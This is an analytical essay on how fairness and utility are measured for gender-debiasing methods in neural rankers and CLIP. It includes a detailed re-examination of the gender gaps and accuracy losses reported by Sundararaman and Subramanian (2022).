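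On the 215 fairness-sensitive queries of Rekabsaz and colleagues, a random order had a higher fairness score (NFaiRR) than every ranker, debiased or not. If one of a query's 200 candidates is relevant, a random order would have an MRR of about 0.03, compared with 0.160 for their fairest ranker. A ranker that ignored the query and sorted passages from most to least neutral would get a perfect NFaiRR of 1.

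### The weight on the penalty

Many debiasing methods add a penalty to the quantity that training minimizes:

total loss = relevance loss + weight × gender penalty

Sundararaman and Subramanian train their BERT ranker with a weighted penalty, the squared difference between the scores of two documents with different gender wording. A weight of zero gives ordinary training, and a larger weight gives stronger debiasing. Training draws the pairs at random from a small batch, so one document can be relevant and the other irrelevant. A heavy penalty then pulls their scores together, and the penalty reaches zero when every document has the same score. They report that very large weights brought the gender gap close to zero but severely damaged retrieval. For the final ranker, they searched 729 combinations of three weights, one for each pairing of male, female and neutral, with each weight ranging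 from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25.

The measure that engineers use to choose among these versions decides what kind of ranker they get. Here are three invented versions, with gaps in percentage points:

| Weight | Career | Child care | Signed average | Mean absolute gap | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +20 | −10 | +5 | 15 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | +8 | −4 | +2 | 6 | 0.39 |
| 1 | +18 | −18 | 0 | 18 | 0.39 |

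An engineer who picks the version with the smallest signed average will choose the third, which is more biased than the second in both categories. Comparing utility won't reveal this, because the two versions have the same utility.

Trying more versions makes this worse. If 160 versions had signed averages scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 5 points, the closest would be only about 0.04 points from zero, by luck. Choosing the version on one set of queries and reporting its gap on another removes the effect of luck. It doesn't fix the problem in the table, because gaps that cancel in the first set will probably cancel in the second too. The chosen version may also be unfair by other measures. Kliachkin, Psaroudaki and colleagues (2024) warn in *Fairness in Ranking* that optimizing one measure of ranking fairness can have this effect.

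### Comparing methods along a trade-off curve

A debiasing method with an adjustable weight produces a different ranker at each setting, and each ranker can be plotted as a point by its utility and fairness. The trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier, joins the rankers that no other setting beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. If one method's curve lies above another's everywhere, it is the better method. Often the curves cross, and then which method is better depends on how much utility and fairness are required.

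In *Fair Enough*, Han and colleagues describe how researchers then pick one version of each method and compare its distance to the ideal point, where both measures are perfect:

distance = √[(1 − accuracy)² + (1 − fairness)²]

They tested four methods on a classifier that predicts 28 occupations from biographies, with groups based on gender and economic status. INLP repeatedly removes the parts of the text representation that reveal a person's group. The other three are forms of adversarial training, which trains the model to prevent a second network from detecting the group. The table shows the distance multiplied by 100 for seven ways of choosing the version, with the best method in bold.

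| Version chosen for | INLP | ADV | DADV | A-ADV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest distance | 41.9 | 39.0 | 37.9 | **36.9** |
| Highest accuracy | **41.9** | 44.6 | 44.7 | 45.4 |
| Highest accuracy with fairness up by 5 points or more | 52.6 | 43.3 | 41.0 | **39.5** |
| Highest accuracy with fairness up by 10 points or more | 52.6 | 41.8 | 40.5 | **39.0** |
| Highest fairness | 70.2 | 49.4 | **39.9** | 62.1 |
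| Highest fairness with accuracy down by at most 5 points | 41.9 | 41.2 | **40.4** | 43.8 |
| Highest fairness with accuracy down by at most 10 points | 41.9 | **41.2** | 41.9 | 42.8 |

Every method comes out best in at least one comparison. Comparing A-ADV at its smallest distance with DADV at its highest accuracy would suggest that A-ADV is far better, but comparing the highest-fairness versions of both would suggest the opposite.

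The original classifier had an accuracy of about 82% and a fairness of about 58%, which puts it at a distance of 45.7 from the ideal. When the version of each method is chosen by fairness alone, three of the four methods (INLP, ADV and A-ADV) are further from the ideal than that, so by this measure they are worse than no debiasing.

Han and colleagues propose measuring the area under the trade-off curve, which avoids having to choose a single version of each model. DADV had the largest area, at 44.5, just ahead of A-ADV at 44.0. The full area includes versions too inaccurate to use, so Han and colleagues also define a partial area that counts only acceptable levels of accuracy or fairness. Neither area nor distance corrects a flawed fairness measure. If fairness were measured with a signed average, versions whose gaps cancel out would appear at the top of the curve.

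The ideal point may also be unattainable. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance*, instead measure the distance to a point on the best curve that the test data allow. A method's own curve may be worse than that one. *Scoring Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that no ranker that scores documents independently, even with randomized scores, achieves the best trade-off for every query. The proof shows that, in certain cases, swapping equally relevant documents from two groups in such a ranker's output reduces unfairness without reducing utility.

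### AdvBert: one method, 240 versions

AdvBert is the name that Rekabsaz and colleagues gave in 2021 to the BERT rankers that they retrained against a second network, the adversary. The adversary guesses whether a query and passage contain gendered words, using the same list of numbers from which BERT calculates relevance. Training proceeds in three stages:

1. Start from a BERT ranker that has already learned to judge relevance.
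2. Freeze the ranker and train only the adversary. About 79% of the training texts had no gendered content, so the researchers balanced the two kinds. Without this step, the adversary learned too little to be useful.
3. Train everything together. The adversary keeps improving its guesses, while BERT receives the adversary's corrections with their sign reversed and multiplied by a weight λ. BERT therefore learns to discard whatever helps the adversary.

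The adversary is trained to tell gendered texts from neutral ones, not male texts from female ones. AdvBert therefore learns to ignore whether a text is gendered, but its training doesn't directly reward treating men and women alike.

The 240 versions came from two sizes of BERT, several values of λ and 20 saved stages of training for each value. To choose among them, the researchers combined the two measures in one score:

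F = (1 + β²) × U × N / (β² × U + N)

U is NDCG and N is NFaiRR, each rescaled so that the worst version gets 0 and the best gets 1. The combined score depends only on utility when β = 0 and only on fairness when β is very large. These are the results for the four-layer ranker. An asterisk marks a statistically significant loss of utility.

| Version | NFaiRR | MRR | NDCG@10 | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
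| Original BERT | 0.854 | 0.216 | 0.252 | 0.406 |
| β = 1 | 0.900 | 0.215 | 0.258 | 0.434 |
| β = 2 | 0.909 | 0.214 | 0.240 | 0.369 |
| β = 5 | 0.920 | 0.184* | 0.220* | 0.376 |
| Fairest | 0.931 | 0.160* | 0.197* | 0.360 |

The fairest version lost 26% of the original MRR and 22% of the NDCG. The version with β = 1 lost almost nothing, but it closed only about half of the fairness gap between the original ranker and a random order, while the fairest version closed four fifths. No version had both an NFaiRR of 0.931 and "no significant loss in utility."

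Finding no significant loss also doesn't show that there was no loss. With β = 2, recall fell by 9%, but this drop was not statistically significant in a test on 215 queries. The rescaling is another weakness because it depends on which versions the researchers trained. Adding one version with very low NDCG would push all the others' U values closer to 1, so differences in fairness would count for more.

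### The Backpack ranker: a weight set after training

The 2025 ranker by Afzali and colleagues lets its operator change the debiasing strength without retraining. It uses a Backpack language model, which gives every word several vectors, called senses, and represents a text as a weighted sum of them. The researchers compared opposites such as "he" and "she", found the two senses that separated them most clearly, and multiplied those senses by a control weight λ. A smaller λ means stronger debiasing.

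| | λ = 1 (no debiasing) | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| MRR@10 | 0.334 | 0.325 |
| NDCG@10 | 0.402 | 0.395 |
| RaB (Boolean), top ten | 0.047 | 0.039 |
| ARaB (Boolean), top ten | 0.047 | 0.042 |

RaB fell by 17% and NDCG by less than 2%. Both bias measures are signed averages, so the fall in RaB doesn't show that the gaps of individual queries shrank. The measured loss in NDCG also depends on the baseline. If the baseline were a GPT-2 ranker of the same size, which had an NDCG of 0.384, debiasing would seem not to have lowered NDCG at all.

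Afzali and colleagues also measured utility and bias on different queries, using about 6,800 general queries for utility and the 1,765 gender-neutral ones for bias. An average fall in NDCG of 0.007 on the general queries could be a fall of 0.07 on a tenth of them and none on the rest. The published figures don't show how much debiasing lowered NDCG on the gender-neutral queries, where it was supposed to reduce bias.

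### Selective debiasing and a combined score

The 2026 reward-gating method for CLIP, by Han and colleagues (a different group), tries to avoid the trade-off by debiasing only some queries. For each query, the system finds the best-matching image, then compares that image's similarity to the query with its average similarity to a set of descriptions of demographic groups. If the difference is below 0.02, the system treats the query as sensitive. It adjusts the model for that query, using a weighted penalty on images of over-represented groups, and then resets the model.

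The researchers judge the result by a combined score called ABLE, which comes from *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* (2024). It is the harmonic mean of accuracy and a fairness term:

ABLE = 2 / (1/accuracy + 1/e^(−MaxSkew))

Accuracy is the share of ImageNet pictures, mostly of everyday objects and animals, that the model labels correctly. Gender MaxSkew on the UTKFace photographs fell from 0.114 to 0.051, while accuracy rose from 68.3% to 70.4% and ABLE from 77.4 to 80.9.

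Most of the gain in accuracy doesn't come from debiasing. The method uses a second CLIP model as a guide, and in the main results the guide was larger than the model being tested. With a guide of the same size, accuracy reached only 68.7%, while MaxSkew was practically unchanged at 0.050. More importantly, the system switched debiasing on for 99.9% of the UTKFace queries and off for 99.9% of the ImageNet ones. ABLE therefore combines the fairness of queries that the system debiased with the accuracy of queries that it left alone. In a test for age bias, debiasing every query reduced ImageNet accuracy from 70.4% to 54.0%. The loss of accuracy on queries about people could be smaller or larger, but ABLE doesn't measure it.

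Because ABLE is a harmonic mean, it gives a low score to a ranker that is fair but useless. With perfect fairness and an accuracy of 0.1%, ABLE is about 0.2 out of 100, whereas a plain average would be about 50. But higher accuracy can still make up for greater skew, just as one category can make up for another in an average over categories. Without debiasing, one version of CLIP had a gender MaxSkew of 0.218 on FairFace and another had 0.138. The more skewed version had the higher ABLE, 73.9 against 73.4, because it was more accurate.

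The scale of the fairness term makes this easier. With two genders and a target of one half, MaxSkew can't exceed ln 2, so the term never falls below 0.5. A model that returned only men for every query, with 70% accuracy, would have an ABLE of 58, compared with 57 for a perfectly balanced model with 40% accuracy. MaxSkew is also averaged over queries before it enters the formula, which can hide one badly skewed topic.

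Rampisela and colleagues found a related fault in plain averages of utility and fairness, which mostly follow whichever measure varies more between systems. They studied recommender systems and defined fairness as equal exposure for individual items. The average and their own distance measure gave different winners in 73.6% of cases in artificial tests, where relevance ranged from none to the maximum, and in 29.2% of cases with real recommenders. This shows that the choice of formula often decides the winner, though it doesn't prove the average wrong. A combined score can help to shortlist versions, but the evaluator should also publish its components.

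### Averaging both measures over the same categories

The gap and the utility measure should cover the same categories, the same queries and the same version of the ranker, with the same weights. Suppose engineers debias a ranker using career queries, and the results are as follows:

| | Gap before | Gap after | NDCG before | NDCG after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career (used in training) | +30 | +6 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
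| Child care | +10 | +10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Politics | +10 | +10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Average of all three | +16.7 | +8.7 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Average without career | +10 | +10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Averaged over all three categories, debiasing roughly halved the gap and reduced NDCG by 15%. Averaged over the two held-out categories, it changed neither. If the gap were averaged over all three categories but NDCG over only the two held-out ones, debiasing would seem to have halved the gap without reducing NDCG, which isn't true of any set of categories. The BERT study has this mismatch: its accuracy averages leave out the training category, where accuracy fell by about 15 points, while its gap averages appear to include it.

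A large general benchmark can also hide a loss of relevance. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* reports that removing a gender component from word representations barely changed the average performance of search systems, and notes that the effect on the overall figure will be insignificant if most queries have little to do with gender. Such a benchmark is still worth running to check whether ordinary searches have suffered, but its result belongs on a separate line. Each category's gap is best reported alongside the NDCG or MRR for that category, before and after debiasing.

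## A published debiasing result re-examined

Sundararaman and Subramanian (2022), in *Exploring Gender Bias in Retrieval Models*, report that their debiasing method reduced a ranker's average gender gap from 11.1 to 5.7 percentage points and its retrieval performance by 2–5%. Another version of the paper, *Debiasing Gender Bias in Information Retrieval Models*, has the same tables. The study is a useful example because it reports gaps for individual test categories, which few papers do.

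The re-examined debiasing method is not the state of the art. Seyedsalehi, Zihayat and Bagheri, in *A Regularization Framework for Gender Bias Mitigation in Dense Neural Rankers*, also add bias and fairness terms to a ranking loss, and the Backpack ranker of Afzali and colleagues is a newer alternative.

### One frozen model and seven small rankers

The ranker uses BERT to turn each query and document into a list of 768 numbers. An "adapter", here a single output layer, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results to give a relevance score z. A standard function then converts z into a probability that the document is relevant. Training changes only the adapter's 768 weights, not BERT.

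The researchers trained one adapter on each of the seven Grep-BiasIR categories and tested each one on all seven. In 42 of the 49 combinations, the test category differs from the training category.

Freezing BERT and using an adapter made the model considerably more accurate outside its training category. When the researchers retrained the whole model, it labelled 93% of documents correctly in its training category but only 51% in the others, about what guessing would achieve, since half of the documents are relevant. With the adapter, accuracy was 92% in the training category and 69% in the others. All the gender results come from the adapter version.

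For debiasing, the researchers added a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = average over pairs of α × (z − z′)²

Here z and z′ are the scores of the two texts in a pair, and α is the weight for their combination of gender wordings. The paper's abstract describes the method as penalizing the model "when it prefers male over female", but the formula squares the difference, so it penalizes a preference for women just as much.

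If the training batches are random, few of the pairs compare versions of the same document. The career category has 120 texts, six for each of 20 queries. A male text has 80 possible partners with different gender wording, and only two of them are versions of the same document. About one pair in 40 therefore compares two versions of one document, and half of the pairs combine a relevant text with a non-relevant one.

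Penalizing those mixed pairs discourages the ranker from separating relevant texts from non-relevant ones. Suppose it correctly scores a relevant text at +2 and a non-relevant one at −2. With α = 1, that pair adds 4² = 16 to the penalty. If the ranker scored both texts at zero, the pair's penalty would fall to zero, and the relevance loss would rise by only about 0.57 per text.

### The 49 gaps before debiasing

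For each combination of training and test category, the study gives the share of documents for which the male, female or neutral version scored highest. These gaps are the male share minus the female share, in percentage points. The gaps and all the averages in the table are new calculations from the printed shares.

| Trained on | Sex and relationships | Career | Child care | Appearance | Cognitive | Domestic work | Physical | Average |
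|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and relationships | −5 | +43 | +45 | −8 | +14 | 0 | +23 | +16.0 |
| Career | 0 | +44 | +20 | +16 | 0 | +20 | +18 | +16.9 |
| Child care | −17 | −16 | +8 | −42 | −14 | +20 | −29 | −12.9 |
| Appearance | −8 | 0 | +50 | 0 | 0 | −20 | −9 | +1.9 |
| Cognitive capabilities | −7 | +13 | +42 | +8 | +25 | +17 | −8 | +12.9 |
| Domestic work | −7 | +29 | +50 | 0 | 0 | −29 | 0 | +6.1 |
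| Physical capabilities | +7 | 0 | +40 | 0 | +29 | +20 | 0 | +13.7 |
| **Average** | −5.3 | +16.1 | +36.4 | −3.7 | +7.7 | +4.0 | −0.7 | **+7.8** |

Of the 49 gaps, 23 favour men, 14 favour women and 12 are zero. The four summaries are:

| Summary of the 49 gaps | Points |
|---|---|
| Signed average | +7.8 |
| Mean absolute gap | 16.7 |
| Root mean square gap | 22.6 |
| Worst gap | 50 |

Sundararaman and Subramanian calculated the published 11.1 differently. They averaged the male and female shares over the seven test categories, took the absolute difference for each row, and then averaged the seven differences. Opposite gaps therefore cancel within a row but not between rows. The result lies between the signed average and the mean absolute gap, and a reader could easily mistake it for the latter, which is 50% larger.

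The ±5.39 given with the published figure is the standard deviation of the seven row gaps, so it measures how much the rankers differ from one another. It is not a confidence interval, and it doesn't show how much the average would change with other test queries.

The row for the ranker trained on sex and relationships contains an error. Its published average shares are 0.32 male, 0.20 female and 0.58 neutral, which add up to 1.10. The row's cells average 0.31, 0.15 and 0.53, so its gap should be 16 points instead of the published 12. In the other six rows, the published gap is within two points of the recalculated one. Recalculating the published average from the cells by the same method gives 11.5.

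Parts of the written interpretation don't match the cells either. According to the paper, the ranker trained on career favours men in every other category except sex and relationships, where the genders are level, but they are also level in cognitive capabilities, where the neutral version won every time. The paper describes the ranker trained on child care as favouring women everywhere except in domestic work, but it also favoured men by 8 points in child care.

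### The weight of the child care column

The ranker trained on appearance shows the clearest cancellation. In child care, the male version won half of the comparisons and the female version won none, a gap of +50. Gaps of −8, −20 and −9 in three other categories offset most of it, and the remaining three categories have no gap. The ranker's published gap is therefore only 2 points, the smallest of the seven published gaps, and a reader would probably conclude from it that the ranker is nearly fair.

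Without child care, this ranker's average would fall from +1.9 to −6.2, and that of the ranker trained on domestic work would fall from +6.1 to −1.2. Two of the seven rankers therefore lean towards men on average only because the test includes child care.

The child care column has a similar effect on the overall result. The signed average over all 49 gaps is +7.8, but it falls to +3.0 without child care, so much of the reported lean towards men comes from that category's 14 queries. Leaving out any other single category gives an average between +6.4 and +10.0.

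Child care is both a training category and a test category in this study, and the two give opposite results. The ranker trained on child care favours women, by 12.9 points on average. But when child care is the test category, all seven rankers favour men, by 36.4 points on average. The paper discusses the first result and concludes that the child care category is biased towards female documents. It doesn't comment on the second, which is the largest lean in the table.

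The second result also contradicts the usual stereotype. The gendered words in Grep-BiasIR include "father" and "dad" for men and "mother" and "mom" for women, so the rankers apparently tended to score texts about fathers above otherwise identical texts about mothers. The researchers don't explain why. They list the most distinctive words in each category, such as "baby", "parents" and "children", and suggest that the model wrongly links them to a gender. But they didn't test this by removing or replacing the words, and a link between "baby" and women wouldn't obviously lead the model to score the male versions higher.

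### What changed after debiasing

The study reports only the average shares in each row for the debiased rankers. The gaps below are signed, unlike those in the published table, which are absolute values.

| Trained on | Male / female / neutral before (%) | Male / female / neutral after (%) | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and relationships | 32 / 20 / 58 | 21 / 27 / 52 | +12 | −6 |
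| Career | 31 / 13 / 56 | 28 / 22 / 50 | +18 | +6 |
| Child care | 16 / 30 / 53 | 22 / 26 / 52 | −14 | −4 |
| Appearance | 21 / 19 / 60 | 21 / 24 / 55 | +2 | −3 |
| Cognitive capabilities | 25 / 11 / 64 | 27 / 36 / 37 | +14 | −9 |
| Domestic work | 28 / 22 / 50 | 28 / 22 / 50 | +6 | +6 |
| Physical capabilities | 30 / 18 / 52 | 31 / 25 / 44 | +12 | +6 |
| **Average with signs** | | | **+7.1** | **−0.6** |
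| **Average without signs** | | | **11.1** | **5.7** |

If the researchers had reported the signed average, debiasing would have appeared to remove almost the whole gap. They took the more cautious approach of using the absolute value of each ranker's gap, which shows that the rankers are still biased in different directions.

The gap shrank in five rows, stayed the same in one and grew slightly in one. Three rankers, those trained on sex and relationships, appearance and cognitive capabilities, switched from favouring men to favouring women. The ranker trained on child care moved towards men, from −14 to −4. The method therefore moved rankers in both directions, as expected from a penalty that treats the two alike.

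The gap shrank even though neutral versions won less often. Their share fell from 55% to 49%, while the female share rose from 18% to 26% and the male share barely changed (26% to 25%). When neutral wins are excluded, the average size of the row gaps fell from 25% to 11%, a larger relative improvement than the published one. For job applicants, this supports the study's conclusion. For a search engine that aims to show gender-free pages, the result is less welcome, because after debiasing a gendered version comes first slightly more often than a neutral one.

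The row for domestic work is identical before and after debiasing, in its average shares and in all seven accuracy figures. The search for penalty weights included zero, so the researchers may have selected a ranker with no penalty. Alternatively, someone may have copied the row by mistake. Either way, the row provides no evidence about debiasing. In the other six rows, the average gap fell from 12.0 to 5.7.

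The most important missing evidence is the 49 gender gaps after debiasing, because very different sets of gaps can produce the same average shares. For example, the ranker trained on career has average shares of 28% male and 22% female. It could have a gap of +6 in every category. It could also have a male share of 49% and a female share of 1% in four categories, giving gaps of +48, and a male share of 0% and a female share of 50% in the other three, giving gaps of −50.

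The published shares put the mean absolute gap after debiasing between 5.7 and 51 points. The upper limit is 51 because a category's gap can't be larger than its male and female shares combined, and those add up to 51% on average. The mean absolute gap was 16.7 points before debiasing, so we can't tell from the published figures whether it fell.

There is no particular reason to suspect the extreme pattern, because the penalty applies to individual pairs of texts and is therefore more likely to shrink gaps everywhere than to create large opposite ones. But each ranker learned from the penalty only in its training category, and the missing cells would show whether the effect carries over to other topics.

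### The cost in accuracy

The study measures utility as accuracy, the share of texts that the ranker correctly labels as relevant or not relevant. Unlike MRR and NDCG, accuracy ignores the order of the texts. A ranker that labels every text correctly has also sorted them correctly, but below that level, higher accuracy does not always mean a better ranking.

| Trained on | Other six categories, before | Other six categories, after | Training category, before | Training category, after |
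|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and relationships | 0.679 | 0.638 | 0.957 | 0.768 |
| Career | 0.713 | 0.685 | 0.892 | 0.642 |
| Child care | 0.719 | 0.710 | 0.905 | 0.667 |
| Appearance | 0.699 | 0.710 | 0.929 | 0.786 |
| Cognitive capabilities | 0.661 | 0.586 | 0.931 | 0.847 |
| Domestic work | 0.686 | 0.686 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Physical capabilities | 0.697 | 0.717 | 0.895 | 0.719 |
| **Average** | **0.694** | **0.676** | **0.915** | **0.761** |

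On the six other categories, accuracy fell by an average of 1.8 points, or 2.5% of its original value, which is within the claimed range of 2–5%. Two rankers improved. The ranker trained on cognitive capabilities lost 7.6 points, well outside the claimed range. Sundararaman and Subramanian partly acknowledge this when they call its drop the largest.

Accuracy on the training category fell by 15.4 points. The ranker trained on career lost 25 points on career and ended up less accurate there than on any of the other six topics. One would expect this if the penalty pulls relevant and non-relevant texts together.

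The row for domestic work confirms that the published gap average includes the training category, unlike the accuracy average. With that category, the row's cells average 28% male and 22% female, as published. Without it, they would average 31% and 19%. If accuracy is averaged over the same seven categories as the gap, debiasing lowers it from 0.725 to 0.688, a loss of 5%, which is at the top of the claimed range instead of near the bottom.

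Guessing scores 50%, so these losses are larger than they look. The rankers' lead over guessing fell from 19.4 points to 17.6 on the other six categories, a loss of 9%, and from 41.5 points to 26.1 on the training category, a loss of 37%.

Part of the original 0.915 accuracy on the training category may reflect memorized examples, however, and losing those would matter less to a real searcher than losing accuracy on new queries. The printed accuracies match whole numbers of texts only if the test covered all six texts for every query. For the ranker trained on career, for example, 0.8917 is 107 out of 120. The researchers therefore seem to have tested each ranker on the same career texts it had trained on, unless they used cross-validation, which they don't mention.

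The same figures make it unclear how the researchers chose the penalty weights. They write that they tuned the weights to keep the drop in retrieval performance within 2–5%. Accuracy on the training category fell by 8 to 25 points in every row that changed, so this limit can hardly have applied there. If it applied to the other six categories instead, as it probably did, those categories influenced the choice of ranker and were not fully held out. But the paper also states that only the validation accuracy on the training category was available, which is hard to reconcile with this reading. If the researchers also used the reported gaps to choose among the 729 combinations of weights, some of the improvement would be due to luck.

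Some of the reduction in the gaps may also come from the scores becoming more random. With random scores, each of the three versions would win about a third of the time and accuracy would be 50%. The debiased ranker trained on cognitive capabilities is the closest of the seven to these figures, with shares of 27%, 36% and 37% and an accuracy of 0.586 on other topics. The ranker trained on physical capabilities doesn't fit this explanation, because its gap halved while its accuracy on other topics rose.

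In their experiments on Grep-BiasIR, Chen and colleagues also could not tell whether a change had neutralized gender or merely added noise. When they added a fixed quantity to a model's representation of the gendered words, the differences between male and female scores moved towards zero whether the quantity was positive or negative.

### How much of the gap could be chance

The study doesn't publish the number of documents behind each share, but we can estimate it roughly from the shares themselves. For example, shares of 8%, 50% and 42% fit one, six and five documents out of twelve. The smallest totals that fit are mostly between 5 and 16, so 12 comparisons per category is a reasonable estimate. The totals are low because Sundararaman and Subramanian counted only documents that the ranker had labelled correctly and dropped ties between the male and female versions.

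With 12 comparisons and the observed share of neutral wins, a ranker with no preference would typically have a gap of about 15 points in a single category. The mean absolute gap before debiasing was 16.7, so its size alone is weak evidence of bias.

Averaging over seven categories reduces the typical chance gap to about 6 points per ranker. Before debiasing, the published average was 11.1, nearly twice that. After debiasing, it was 5.7, about what a ranker with no preference would show. Even a perfect method would probably not bring the average much lower on a test of this size, so the remaining 5.7 points are not evidence that the rankers are still biased.

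The strength of the evidence for a bias before debiasing is harder to judge. An unbiased ranker's gap would fall between −14 and +14 points in 95% of cases, and only two of the seven rankers, those trained on career and on sex and relationships, are outside this range. Six of the seven lean towards men, but this is weaker evidence than seven independent tests would give. All the rankers use the same frozen BERT and are tested on the same documents, so an accidental feature of a few documents could affect them all.

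This matters most for child care. If the +50 gaps in that column come from six male wins, no female wins and six neutral ones, an unbiased ranker would produce a result this one-sided about 3% of the time. Across seven categories with six gendered wins each, the chance of at least one such result is about 20%. All seven rows lean the same way, but they reuse the same few documents, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems.

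The evidence that the training topic affects the direction of the gap is somewhat better. The rankers trained on career and on child care differ by 30 points, although they share BERT and the test queries. By chance alone, the highest and lowest of seven unrelated rankers would typically be about 20 points apart. However, the study seems to have trained each ranker only once, so the order of the training examples could account for some of the difference.

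The gaps before and after debiasing also come from partly different documents, because each gap covers only correctly labelled documents and accuracy changed after debiasing. A document on which the original ranker strongly favoured the male version could have dropped out because the debiased ranker labelled it wrongly. This would reduce the gap without any improvement in how the ranker treats gender.

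### What the results support and what would settle the rest

The results are evidence of a lean towards men before debiasing, but they don't establish its exact size. Chen and colleagues found a similar lean in five other models, which strengthens this finding. They also found correlations of 0.83 to 0.89 between the male–neutral and female–neutral score differences. Most of the score difference between a gendered text and its neutral version is therefore common to both genders, and the male–female difference is a smaller, additional effect.

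The results also support the claim that debiasing reduced the average gap for most of the seven rankers, whichever gender the gap had favored, with a modest average loss of accuracy on other topics. They don't show that the debiased rankers retrieve documents "in a balanced fashion across genders", as the abstract puts it, because the gaps in individual categories are unknown.

The most useful missing item is a second table of 49 cells for the debiased rankers, with the number of documents in each cell. It would show whether the child care gaps disappeared and whether new gaps took their place. Readers could then calculate the mean absolute gap and compare it with the earlier 16.7.

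Seven rankers, each with an original and a debiased version, scored about 702 texts, giving about 9,828 individual scores. With these, an evaluator could restore the ties, compare the same documents before and after debiasing, calculate NDCG and run a shuffle test. With scores from several training runs, the evaluator could also check whether the improvement depends on one adapter that happened to turn out well.

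Even then, only the researchers could say which queries they used to choose the penalty weights, and 14 queries would still be too few to show whether the child care result holds for a larger set. Someone could test this by writing a hundred child care queries, making a male and a female version of every document, and running the original and debiased rankers on all of them.
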